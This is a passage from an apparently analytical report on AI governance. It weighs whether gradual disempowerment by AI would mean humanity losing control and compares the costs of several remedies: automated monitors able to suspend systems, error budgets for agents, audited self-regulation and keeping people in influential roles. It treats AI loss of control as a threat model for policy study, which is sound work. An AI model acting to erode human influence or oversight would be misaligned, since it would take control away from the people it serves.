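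There are good reasons to doubt that the process would end with humanity as a whole losing control. Retired people do little paid work, yet many democratic governments protect their pensions because retirees vote. Norway remained a democracy after oil began to pay for much of its public spending, although its democratic institutions were strong before the oil arrived. People would also still own the AI companies, so part of the danger is that a few people would gain power over everyone else. That would be very bad for most people, but it differs from humanity as a whole losing control.

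The argument is therefore a forecast about incentives, with little direct evidence so far. Researchers could test part of it by measuring whether spending follows public opinion less closely as a government's revenue from workers falls, using the methods that Wlezien and Soroka applied in 17 countries. They would have to control for other differences between countries.

### What each remedy would cost

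These analyses recommend different remedies because they locate the failure in different places.

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Automated monitoring, with power to suspend a system | Authorities learn too little, too late | False alarms, access to company secrets, monitors that may share the same flaws |
| Limits on what agents may do | Too many kinds of disturbance | Lost useful work |
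| Audited self-regulation | Authorities lack staff and detailed knowledge | Companies may satisfy the auditor without becoming safer |
| Gradual, reversible use of AI | Organisations lose skills they still need | Paying for people and AI at the same time |
| Duties that grow with a company's importance, and help for competitors | Many organisations fail in the same way | More developers to oversee |
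| Keeping people in influential roles | States and firms stop responding to people | Slower or dearer services |

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* favours overseeing systems while they are running, possibly with authority to suspend them, and argues that this is feasible only with automation. It cites a recommendation that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority develop AI agents to supervise firms. Automated oversight would address the problem of speed most directly. But a monitor that wrongly called for a suspension once every thousand days at each of five developers would raise almost two false alarms a year in total. An agency would need staff able to check an alarm within minutes, and such people could probably earn much more at the companies they were checking.

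Telukunta and colleagues propose a less drastic response, an "error budget" that adjusts how much agents may do on their own. If the target is 99.9 per cent good decisions, agents may make 1,000 errors in a million decisions, and a company reduces their freedom as they use up that allowance. This works well for frequent, minor mistakes such as wrong refunds. A government should not use it for attacks on power grids, because one error could do more harm than the other 999 together.

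Some remedies also conflict. Encouraging new developers would make the industry less dependent on three companies, but it would give authorities more companies to inspect and might increase the pressure to release models early. Requiring the strongest safeguards only from the largest companies would reduce the burden on newcomers, but a small company may also build a dangerous model. Governments could reduce this conflict by basing safety duties on what a model can do and adding duties for companies whose failure would disrupt many others.

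The costs of the remedies for gradual disempowerment are the hardest to estimate. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* summarises the remedies proposed by Kulveit and colleagues as measuring how much influence people are losing, preventing excessive influence by AI, and strengthening human influence. Measurement is fairly cheap and would be useful even if the forecast of disempowerment proved wrong. Keeping human officials in charge of welfare decisions, for instance, would cost more in salaries and slow the decisions down, and people also make mistakes that software might avoid.

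The disadvantage would be greater still where states compete. A government that kept people involved in every step of a military decision might fear losing to a rival that did not. Each state's restraint would then depend on being able to check the other's, which would again require information that the other state had reason to hide.
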